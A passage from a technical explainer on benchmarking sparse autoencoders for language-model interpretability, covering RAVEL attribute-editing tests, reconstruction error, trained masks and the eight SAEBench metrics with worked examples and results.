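| Apollo SAE, final output only | 54 | 44 | 67 | 84 |
| Apollo SAE, later layers too | 59 | 44 | 1 | 83 |

Scores for changing the continent were within five points of these. Only the OpenAI SAE scored about as high as the neurons, and no SAE scored close to DAS.

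The neuron baseline may not separate country from continent at all. To change the country at layer 1, its mask swapped 89% of the coordinates, after which the country matched the source city in 96% of cases and the continent stayed the same in 46%. To change the continent, the mask swapped only 12%, after which the country stayed the same in 97% of cases and the continent matched the source in 48%. Replacing the whole city in the first task and doing nothing in the second would give much the same figures if a little under half of the pairs share a continent, because the continent answer is right either way for those pairs. This is probably what happened, since the continent figure for neurons also lies between 46% and 49% at layer 5. If so, a mask can score about 74% on this test without separating the two attributes, and the OpenAI SAE did no better than that.

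DAS did separate them, but the test was easy because its pairs recombine the same 40 cities that occur in training. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this split to give the SAEs their best chance, and it helps DAS as well. With 768 dimensions and only 40 cities, a linear method can memorise each city, as on RAVEL's Context split. The 94% therefore shows that a suitable subspace exists for these cities, but it is weaker evidence about cities in general.

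### How much reconstruction is to blame

Poor reconstruction probably explains most of the gap between Bloom's SAE and DAS at layer 1. GPT-2 named the right country on only 56% of prompts after reconstruction alone, so no choice of latents was likely to bring the SAE's score close to that of DAS. The layer 5 SAE preserved more of the model's knowledge and scored 21 points higher.

With the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction at layer 1, the model lost only 5% of the countries, but the SAE's edits scored 21 points below DAS. Poor reconstruction can't explain most of that gap. The linear classifier from the first RAVEL test can't explain it either, because this time a mask trained on the edits picked the latents. The remaining explanations are the dictionary itself or possibly a mask that missed good latents.

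The Apollo SAEs' low scores at layer 5 probably understate what swapping their latents can achieve, because the trained masks seem to have fallen short. The SAEs' reconstructions at that layer kept 83% to 84% of the countries. A mask that swapped every latent would in effect insert the reconstruction of the source city, so it should have produced the source's country about that often. The trained masks produced it 66% of the time.

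In the table, the second Apollo SAE's reconstruction at layer 1 kept 1% of the countries, yet swapping its latents produced the source city's country 86% of the time. It is not obvious how the swap could repair such a poor reconstruction, and one of the two measurements may be wrong.

The size of the reconstruction error also doesn't reliably predict how much it harms the model's answers. At layer 5, the first Apollo SAE had a mean squared error of about 2,400, against 940 for Bloom's, but it preserved more of the model's correct answers about countries. This may be because it was trained on the model's output, and Chaudhary and Geiger count the result as weak evidence for such end-to-end training. At the last layer, Bloom's SAE had an error of about 850,000, but the model still answered every prompt correctly, because nothing at the city's token can reach the final token, where the model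 produces its answer, after that layer.

### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues adopted the trained mask for *SAEBench* and moved the test to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. They use two of RAVEL's five entity types, with three attributes each:

- cities, with country, continent and language
- Nobel laureates, with country of birth, field and gender

This drops verbs and one of the two pairs that stayed entangled in Llama2-7B, latitude and longitude, but keeps the other, country and language.

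For each attribute, the evaluation uses the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. The SAE encodes the last token of the base entity and of the source entity. A mask is then trained on 7,000 examples and scored on 3,000 others. In half of the training examples the target attribute should change, and in the other half another attribute should stay the same, so training raises Cause and Isolation together.

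Reconstruction error comes in at the point where the edited latents go back into the model. Write z for the latents of the base, z′ for the latents after the swap, and D and c for the decoder's weights and offset, as before. The SAE's reconstruction of the activation x is Dz + c, and its error is x − (Dz + c). An experimenter can either insert the edited reconstruction alone,

new activation = Dz′ + c

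or add the original error back,

new activation = Dz′ + c + [x − (Dz + c)] = x + D(z′ − z)

The second version changes x only along the directions of the swapped latents. Karvonen and colleagues use it for some of their other metrics, so that a large error cannot affect the result. For RAVEL they leave the error out, because adding it back lowered Cause and often lowered Disentangle by about 0.02.

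This is probably because the error also contains information. If the SAE fails to capture part of what marks Paris as French, that part stays in the error, and adding it back makes the model more likely to answer France after an edit that should have moved Paris to Japan. Leaving the error out also does harm, because anything the SAE missed about the language of Paris is lost. The 0.02 is the net effect of both, so it doesn't measure all the harm reconstruction does. It does mean that the choice between the two formulas matters little for well-trained SAEs on this model, and that Karvonen and colleagues chose the one that favours the SAEs.

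The skyline, an MDAS rotation trained jointly with a mask, scores 0.87. It has many more parameters to fit, so it was trained for 10 passes over the data instead of 2.

The standard open SAEs for this model come from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024. Chanin ran the test five times on the one with about 65,000 latents at layer 12. It averaged 0.706, with Cause at 0.676 and Isolation at 0.736. The edit therefore produced the intended value about two-thirds of the time, and roughly a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same came out wrong. The Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at the same layer scored 0.696, so having four times as many latents raised the score by only 0.01, all of it from Cause.

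An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, and the larger SAE covers a little over half of the distance from there to the skyline. This is much better than the first SAE's result, and it suggests that at least some SAEs can probably isolate attributes to some degree. The remaining gap of 0.16 could come from the dictionary, the reconstruction, or the skyline's extra training.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on identical data in identical order, then scored them with the same mask procedure. Their results are the best evidence that the choice of dictionary affects RAVEL scores. Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity, and every other design also beat the plain ReLU SAE. Better reconstruction cannot explain the Matryoshka SAEs' lead, because they reconstructed less well than the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

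### Why the scores don't belong in one table

Nearly everything else changed along with the SAEs between the 48.6% score from 2024 and Gemma Scope's 70.6%, so the 22-point difference doesn't measure how much SAEs improved.

| | Huang and colleagues | Chaudhary and Geiger | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama2-7B | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
| Attributes | 23, over five entity types | country and continent of cities | 6, of cities and laureates |
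| SAEs | one, trained on 100,000 activations per entity type | four public SAEs | Gemma Scope, and their own SAEs trained on 500 million tokens |
| Selection of latents | linear classifier | trained mask | trained mask |
| Supervision for the selection | attribute labels | edited outputs, for both Cause and Isolation | edited outputs, for both Cause and Isolation |
| Test items | new entities or new templates | new pairings of familiar cities | 3,000 separate examples |

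The three tests also differ in difficulty. The best supervised method scored 60% on unseen entities in the first, about 95% in the second and 87% in the third. These differences come partly from the language model and partly from the choice of attributes. The score a method must beat to be meaningful also varies. On the 40 cities it is probably near 74%, as explained above. In the *SAEBench* version, gender could have a similar effect. Most Nobel laureates are men, so unless the pairs exclude shared values, an edit that does nothing will often give the "right" gender.

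Ranking Sun and colleagues' Llama3-8B results alongside *SAEBench* scores would hide the gap between MDAS and an SAE trained without labels. On the *SAEBench* version of RAVEL, a skyline built on MDAS beats the Gemma Scope SAE by 16 points. But that SAE's score of 70.6% is almost the same as that of Sun and colleagues' MDAS baseline, which averaged 66.9% on cities and 74.8% on laureates, or 70.8% over the two entity types that *SAEBench* uses.

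Neither later test ran the old linear classifier on its SAEs, so it is unknown how much of the higher scores comes from better dictionaries and how much from better feature selection.

### What a trained mask adds

Unlike the linear classifier, a trained mask selects latents by their effect on the answer. A drawback is that the mask can separate two attributes using a combination of latents even if no single latent in it separates them.

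Take an invented example in two dimensions, in which the first coordinate of an activation carries a city's continent and the second its language. An SAE has two latents with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each of them mixes the two attributes equally, so neither is a latent for the continent. Suppose that going from Paris to Tokyo raises both latents by 1. Swapping only the first moves the activation by (0.7, 0.7), which changes the language along with the continent. Swapping both moves it by

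(0.7, 0.7) + (0.7, −0.7) = (1.4, 0)

which changes the continent alone. A mask trained on both Cause and Isolation will pick the pair. It may even carry over to other cities. If the two latents rise by 1.2 and 0.8 instead, the activation moves by (1.4, 0.28), and the small shift in the second coordinate may not be enough to change the language answer. The SAE then gets a high Disentangle score, although someone who read its latents one by one would find no latent for the continent.

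Real masks involve far more combinations. If 100 latents are active at a token, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets to swap, and training can use 7,000 labelled examples to search among them. The masks on GPT-2 also selected many latents. At layer 1, the mask for the OpenAI SAE swapped about a third of the latents active at the city's name to change the continent and about 70% to change the country, so it was far from isolating a single latent that stands for "country".

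Training the same mask on coordinates that have no special meaning tests for this. If they score as well as the SAE, the score comes from the mask rather than the SAE's features. In the first RAVEL test, a multi-task mask on the raw coordinates of Llama2-7B scored 53.7%, five points more than the SAE with its classifier. On GPT-2, where the neurons and the SAEs both had trained masks, the best SAE was two points ahead of the neurons at layer 1 and three behind at layer 5. Chaudhary and Geiger's neuron baseline is therefore more informative than their DAS skyline. An SAE could score below DAS and still be useful, but these SAEs had no consistent advantage over the raw coordinates.

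Gemma Scope's 0.706 is harder to interpret in this way. The dictionary clearly contributes to the score, since SAEs of different designs score differently under the same procedure, and Chanin found that scrambling the decoder lowers the score to 0.29. But scrambling the decoder also ruins the reconstruction, so the drop doesn't show that individual latents match attributes.

The mask may also help explain why RAVEL scores in *SAEBench* kept improving as SAEs became less sparse. The best results came at an L0 above 400, although researchers usually prefer an L0 between 20 and 200 because the latents are easier to interpret there. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one latent, which makes them harder to separate. That is plausible, but a denser code also reconstructs the activation better and gives the mask more latents to combine. Either could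 raise the score without any latent matching a concept better.

### Newer autoencoders and supervised methods

Later SAEs have not scored much higher than Gemma Scope on this test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained on whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. One of these SAEs averaged 0.717 over five training runs (standard deviation 0.009), with Cause at 0.698 and Isolation at 0.736. Its lead of 0.011 over Gemma Scope is about as large as the variation between training runs. This is still a respectable result for SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens.

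*AdaptiveK* (2025) introduces an SAE that uses more latents for more complex text. It reports a Cause score of 0.6, about twice that of other SAEs at similar sparsity, and an Isolation score of 0.65, also higher than the others'. The two scores average about 0.63. The other SAEs, with Cause near 0.3 and Isolation below 0.65, must have averaged less than 0.5, which is what an edit that changes nothing would score. Outperforming them is weak evidence of how well the new design isolates attributes.

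*C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to reduce feature splitting and feature absorption, two known faults of SAEs. The penalty reduced both compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but the two SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL. Either these faults are not what limits SAEs on RAVEL, or the mask already works around them. For example, if one latent covers most European cities and a few narrower latents cover the rest, the mask can select all of them.

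Among supervised featurizers, HyperDAS beats MDAS on average, but its lead varies widely. HyperDAS scores 82.4% on cities, compared with 66.9% for MDAS, while the two are nearly level on laureates, at 75.3% and 74.8%.

Unlike MDAS, HyperDAS can read an attribute from one token of the source and write it to a different token of the base. In three-token city names, it usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-last. Sun and colleagues point out that a method that has really located a concept should read and write it in the same place. When they trained a separate version for each entity type that had to treat base and source alike, the average over the five types fell from 84.7% to 76.9%, just above the 76.0% of MDAS. Most of the loss came from verbs, where the score dropped from 96.0% to 62.6%. On cities, the restricted version scored 83.9%, slightly better than the unrestricted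 one, so HyperDAS's advantage over MDAS on cities does not depend on reading and writing in different places.

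## SAEBench: what its eight metrics compute

An SAE that edits facts cleanly on RAVEL may still have latents that nobody can interpret, or lose much of the information the model needs to predict text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single ideal measure exists, so the best way to judge an SAE is to test several properties that its users care about. *SAEBench* therefore groups eight metrics, including its version of RAVEL, under four headings.

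| Heading | Metric | What happens to the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | They rebuild the activation, and the model continues from the copy |
| Interpretability | Autointerp | A language model describes each one and predicts where it fires |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing | A classifier sees only one, two or five of them |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | A test looks for gaps in latents for a word's first letter |
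| Disentanglement | RAVEL | A mask swaps some of them between two entities |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | An edit pushes those for biology below zero |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | An edit deletes those for a misleading cue |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | An edit deletes those for one class of text |

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight results into one score. Any choice of weights would be arbitrary, because the metrics differ in scale and noise, and because someone who wants to read latents one by one has different priorities from someone who wants a faithful copy of the activation.

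SAEBench was also designed to be quick enough to use while developing a new SAE. The full set of tests takes about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on one consumer graphics card, plus some preparation that can be reused for later SAEs. It is fast partly because k-sparse probing, SCR and TPP use stored activations, without running the language model again. The drawback is that these three metrics measure how latents relate to a classifier that the researchers trained, and can't be used to tell whether the language model uses those latents.

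Most of the metrics also need labelled concepts, such as professions or first letters, so they test only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Loss recovered and autointerp need no labels.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Write L for the model's average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. Then

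loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that gives the same loss as zeroing the activation scores 0.

As the GPT-4 result from Gao and colleagues showed, this scale makes the harm from an SAE look small, because zeroing an activation raises the loss so much. For example, if the loss were 2.4 for the untouched model, 12.0 with the activation zeroed and 2.6 with the reconstruction, the score would be 9.4 / 9.6, or 0.98. If the SAE raised the loss by twice as much, to 2.8, the score would still be 0.96.

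A high score shows that the reconstruction keeps most of what later layers need for ordinary text, but it doesn't measure whether individual latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues include a principal component analysis baseline that reconstructs activations perfectly when it uses every component. But nearly all its components, about 2,300 on Gemma-2-2B, are active on every token. The score is therefore informative only alongside L0, and Karvonen and colleagues consider good results on both necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

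### k-sparse probing

In k-sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognise a concept from only the k most relevant latents. The benchmark's 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets and cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages in GitHub code, and topics in news articles.

One of the test's tasks is to tell whether a biography describes a nurse. The SAE encodes up to 128 tokens of each text, and the test averages each latent's activation over those tokens. It then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between biographies of nurses and the other biographies, and trains a logistic regression on those latents alone. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the test texts, averaged over the tasks. Karvonen and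 colleagues run the test with k at 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on 1, because a concept is easiest to study when a single latent represents it.

A high score at k = 1 means that, for most of these concepts, the SAE has a latent whose average activation separates the texts well. It's weaker evidence that the latent represents the concept, since a latent for hospitals could pick out texts about nurses, and a latent for the word "le" could pick out French. Karvonen and colleagues guarded against one such shortcut by removing the first 150 characters of each code file, which often contain a licence notice, though they call this a crude fix. Averaging also loses information about where a latent fires. Over 100 tokens, a latent that is 50 on one token and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that is 0.5 on every token.

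### Feature absorption

A latent can do well as a classifier and still miss cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that latent 6510 in a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". Latent 1085 fired on "short" in its various spellings instead.

The model could still identify S as the first letter of "short", so the information had to be encoded somewhere. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect words starting with S and compared its direction with those of the two latents. Latent 1085, the one for "short", aligned with the classifier only about a fifth as much as latent 6510, but on "short" it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Deleting latent 1085 hurt the model's ability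 to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. When they first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the classifier's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect, which showed that this latent had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

Sparsity favours this for the same reason that it favours a comma latent over a general punctuation latent. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs two active latents with values of 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. An SAE with a merged latent in the direction (s + t)/√2 needs only that latent, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the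 merged latent gives a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty, provided the general S latent is inactive on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one feature so that it occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

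In their original test, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which none of the main latents for a letter fired, then deleted the other latents to see whether one of them carried the letter. They acknowledged that this test missed cases in which the main latent fired weakly or several latents shared the absorbed feature, and that it stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved information about the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so deleting latents at the word itself changes little.

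*SAEBench* drops the deletions and measures how much each latent contributes along the classifier's direction:

1. Train a linear classifier for each letter on activations for tokens from the model's vocabulary. Let p be its direction, with length one.
2. Find the main latents for the letter. The best single latent counts, and so does each further one that raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. This avoids penalising ordinary feature splitting, such as one latent for capital L and another for small l.
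3. For each test token that the linear classifier gets right, compute every latent's contribution, which is its value times the overlap of its direction with p. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from all others that contribute positively.
4. If M is at least as large as the activation's own component along p, the token's absorption score is 0. Otherwise

absorption = A / (A + M)

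Absorption is the share of the SAE's evidence for the letter that comes from latents other than the main ones. Suppose the activation's component along p is 10 for three tokens. On "snake" the main latent contributes the full 10, so absorption is 0. On "short" it contributes nothing and another latent contributes 9, so absorption is 1. On "sugar" it contributes 6 and two others contribute 2 and 1, so absorption is 3/9 = 0.33. The average is 0.44. Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus this average, here 0.56, so that higher is better.

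The revised test detects partial absorption, but it probably also counts some chance overlaps as absorption. Karvonen and colleagues' first version, from December 2024, required an absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along p, but the published settings have no such minimum. Any active latent that points slightly towards p adds to A, and latents that point slightly away do not subtract from it, so chance overlaps accumulate.

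A high score shows that the latents for first letters have few gaps. It doesn't directly measure other hierarchies, such as whether a latent for mammals fires on pigs, although the argument from sparsity applies to them too. Poor training can also produce a good score. In December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training and found that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They concluded that the earlier result was due to many dead latents, which never fire.

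### Autointerp

Autointerp uses a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in place of a researcher who reads latents by eye. It tests 1,000 latents per SAE, chosen from those that are not dead, on text from a sample of 2 million tokens.

For each latent, GPT-4o mini receives passages in which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of the latent. It then receives the description and 14 new, unmarked passages in random order: two from those that activate the latent most strongly, two sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten chosen at random. It predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

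A judge can score well without telling the passages apart, because most of them are random. If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge that answers "none of them" every time gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%, so a score of 0.8 is only about nine percentage points better. *SAEBench* adapted this kind of scoring, called detection, from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead scores detection by the area under the ROC curve, where a judge that cannot tell the passages apart gets 0.5 whatever the mix.

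A high score means that a short description is enough to distinguish passages where the latent fires strongly from random text. The test barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. If a latent fires only on natural selection and the description is "biology", the judge will rarely be wrong, because few random passages concern biology. The test also barely penalizes absorption. A latent for mammals that never fires on pigs would score almost as well as one that does, since hardly any of its 14 passages would mention a pig.

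### Does autointerp score the latent or its description?

A low autointerp score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that GPT-4o mini wrote a bad description of a clear latent or failed to apply a good one. The score depends on how many passages the describing model is given, which ones, and how the prompt presents them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that such choices dominate the variance in autointerp scores. Comparing SAEs under one fixed procedure reduces this problem, but the procedure could still suit some kinds of latent better than others.

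In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) proposed measuring a latent's interpretability without writing a description of it. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if they can't put the difference into words. In their main test, intruder detection, the evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate the latent about equally strongly, and the fifth activates other latents but not this one. The evaluator has to pick the odd one out, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

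Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall, and 78% of the time on the passages that activated a latent most strongly. Autointerp in *SAEBench* draws its positive examples mainly from strong activations, so it probably makes latents look clearer than they are across their full range of activations.

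They also had language models take the test and compared several automatic scores with the human results on the same latents.

| Automatic score | Needs a description? | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | no | 0.75 |
| Example embedding | no | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | yes | 0.77 |
| Detection | yes | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small text-comparison model to check whether passages that activate a latent are similar, so it takes little compute. Paulo and Belrose had to train that model further, and without this the correlation was only 0.42. In fuzzing, the judge sees a description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

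Detection, the method that *SAEBench* adapted, agreed with people least, which is a reason to be cautious about autointerp. This doesn't show that descriptions are the problem, because fuzzing also relies on a description and matched the human scores as well as the methods that don't. Most of the gap may arise because detection makes the judge assess a whole passage without marks, while fuzzing, example embedding and intruder detection all mark tokens. The comparison also favours tests that resemble intruder detection, because Paulo and Belrose used human intruder scores as the standard.

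Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, removed the language model from the scoring altogether. They used GPT-4.1 once, to write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, in which the second story describes the opposite of the first. For "computer", one story is about an immensely powerful machine and the other about a useless device that cannot add two numbers. Let V₁ and V₂ be the average values of all latents over each story. After rescaling, the benchmark computes

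contrast = the largest entry of |V₁ − V₂|

independence = the largest entry of |(V₁ + V₂) − its average over all story pairs|

score = contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

The sparsity term penalises SAEs with many active latents. The contrast term is high if at least one latent responds very differently to the two stories, and the independence term is high if at least one latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. Because these two terms use only the largest entry, one responsive latent per pair of stories is enough for a good score, even if the others are uninterpretable.

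Gulko and colleagues support the score by its agreement with *SAEBench*'s interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.55 without the sparsity term. It rose to 0.71 after they tried different weights for the term and kept the one that gave the best agreement, so some of that agreement comes from fitting the weight. The term may also help only because SAEs with a low L0 tend to do well on autointerp, in which case it adds no information about what the latents mean. And if autointerp partly measures the quality of descriptions, matching its ranking cannot show that *CE-Bench* measures the latents any better. The benchmark could still be useful as a repeatable filter that needs few resources during training, which is how Gulko and colleagues recommend using it.

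Intruder detection is better supported as a replacement because people can take the same test. But both methods test only which inputs make a latent fire, not whether the language model uses the latent.

### Unlearning, and why deletion is a harder test

The remaining metrics change latents and measure the effect. Unlearning tests whether changing latents can suppress knowledge of dangerous biology without affecting other knowledge. The metric follows *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which gives the example of a latent that activates on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation.

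The procedure selects latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they would fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects (history, geography, computer science and ageing). Both sets include only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order of the options. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discard those that lower accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and keep the one with the lowest accuracy on biology.

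A high score means that some edit made the model fail on biology with little harm elsewhere. The knowledge may still be in the model, since the edit may just disrupt the model whenever a text is about biology. The score also depends on the editing rule. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changed the rule and reports that the model kept more of its harmless knowledge than with the original rule.

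Forcing a latent to a value it would not normally have is a form of steering. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. They introduced SCR and TPP partly for this reason, and both delete latents by setting them to zero.

Suppose five latents each add 2 to the evidence that a text is about a woman, for a total of 10, and a classifier labels the text "woman" whenever the total is above 1. Deleting four latents leaves 2, so the label changes only when all five are deleted. Steering can change the label by forcing a single latent from 2 to −8, which brings the total to 0 although the other four still carry the concept. Success by deletion is therefore better evidence than success by steering that the researcher has found all the latents for a concept, which Karvonen and colleagues call completeness.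 They also want deletion to leave other concepts alone, which they call isolation.

### From SHIFT to spurious correlation removal

Both metrics are based on SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). SHIFT is meant to repair a classifier that has learned the wrong cue, without new labelled data.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could use gender just as well as profession. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier had mostly learned gender, since its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

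To repair the classifier, Marks and colleagues found the 67 latents that mattered most to it, from SAEs at many points in the model. They read the passages on which each latent fired and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including latents that promote words associated with women. Deleting these 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%. A classifier trained directly on the balanced data with the right labels reached 93.0% on profession.

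SCR turns this into a score for an SAE:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

With the numbers from Marks and colleagues, SCR is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1, or about 0.86, which means the deletion achieved about 86% of the possible improvement. SCR is 0 if a deletion does nothing and negative if it makes the classifier worse.

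A benchmark for hundreds of SAEs can't have a person read latents for each one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first gave that job to a language model and then found that a simple ranking gave similar results. The ranking needs a second classifier, trained to detect the unwanted cue, here gender. Each latent's score is

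attribution = (overlap of the latent's direction with the gender classifier's direction) × (its average value for one gender − its average value for the other)

A latent with an overlap of 0.3 that averages 4 on women's biographies and 1 on men's gets an attribution of 0.9. A latent that averages 4 on both gets 0, however large its overlap. On Gemma-2-2B and a smaller model, SCR scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so *SAEBench* ranks latents by attribution and skips the filter. For its main results, it deletes the 20 latents with the largest attribution, positive or negative, and for other results it deletes between 5 and 500. It covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the cue.

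Automating SHIFT removed much of what made it a test of interpretability. Marks and colleagues needed no gender labels and did not have to know in advance that gender was the problem, because they could see it in the latents. SCR uses labels for the cue and includes no test of whether anyone can understand the latents it deletes. The correlation of 0.81 offers some reassurance, though the filter was lenient and kept a latent if even a few tokens were distantly related to the concept.

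On the balanced test set, the two accuracies can add up to at most 150%. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about profession also matches gender, but for a female professor or a male nurse, every answer matches exactly one of the two. The two accuracies of Marks and colleagues' original classifier added up to 149.3%, so its accuracy on profession could hardly rise unless its match with gender fell. SCR thus measures how far a deletion shifts the classifier from one cue to the other. It is less strict than the argument for deletion suggests, because a deletion can earn a good score by weakening gender enough for profession to decide most answers, even if some latents for gender remain.

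Karvonen and colleagues reversed the direction of the shift in their 2024 tests because they found that classifiers trained on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. They had to delete the latents for profession and measure the improvement on gender to get a change large enough to compare SAEs. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%. This is still a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but it no longer resembles the practical task of removing a bias.

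A high SCR score shows that a small group of an SAE's latents carries much of one cue and little of the other. The same latents could also carry a third concept, such as age or nationality, without changing the score, as long as the classifier did not depend on that concept.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide, and few datasets offer that. TPP works with any dataset of texts sorted into several classes. *SAEBench* uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of Amazon product.

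The test trains one linear classifier per class, to tell that class from a mix of the others. It ranks latents by attribution, as in SCR, but keeps only those that count in favour of the class. It then deletes the top latents for one class at a time and measures how much accuracy every classifier loses:

TPP = average drop for the class whose latents were deleted − average drop for the other classes

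Here is an invented example with three professions. The numbers are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Latents deleted | Accountant classifier | Architect classifier | Attorney classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Architect | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Attorney | 12 | 2 | 27 |

The drops on the diagonal average (30 + 24 + 27) / 3 = 27. The other six average (2 + 10 + 3 + 1 + 12 + 2) / 6 = 5. TPP is therefore 27 − 5 = 22 points, or 0.22. This single score doesn't show that accountants and attorneys share some latents, perhaps for offices or finance, while architects are nearly separate.

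Unlike SCR, TPP is not scaled by the largest attainable score. If a classifier starts at 95% accuracy and half of its test texts belong to the class, guessing would still get 50%, so the largest drop would normally be 45 points. A TPP of 0.22 is then about half of the practical maximum. Classifiers that start with lower accuracy have less room to drop, so scores from different language models are hard to compare.

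A TPP score is high only when deleting the latents damages the target class's classifier a lot and the others little, so a high score is good evidence that those latents are specific to one class among those tested. The choice of classes matters, since telling dentists from filmmakers is easier than telling dentists from surgeons. A score near zero may mean that the top latents hold too little of the concept for deletion to matter, or that they hold several classes and deleting them damages all the classifiers equally. When the test deletes only a few latents, scores are often close to zero anyway, and Chanin found that comparisons between single runs in this setting mostly reflect noise.

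## SAEBench results for more than 200 autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs for the benchmark so that they could compare designs with everything else held fixed. They used seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and p-annealing. The Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, while p-annealing starts from the L1 penalty and gradually changes it towards a count of active latents. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target sparsities, from an L0 of 20 to 640, on two language models, which makes 252 combinations. Designs that rely on a penalty don't hit their target exactly, so the actual L0 values run up to about 1,000.

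Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order. The activations came from the residual stream in the middle of each model, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The results below are for the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B unless otherwise noted.

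### The Matryoshka lead

At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics, although they reconstructed activations less well than several other SAE architectures.

| Metric | Best design at L0 40–200 | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, clearly so only below 100 | high |
| Autointerp | no clear winner | low |
| k-sparse probing | Matryoshka, narrowly | moderate |
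| Feature absorption | Matryoshka | high |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | above 400 |
| SCR | Matryoshka | moderate |
| TPP | Matryoshka | above 400 |
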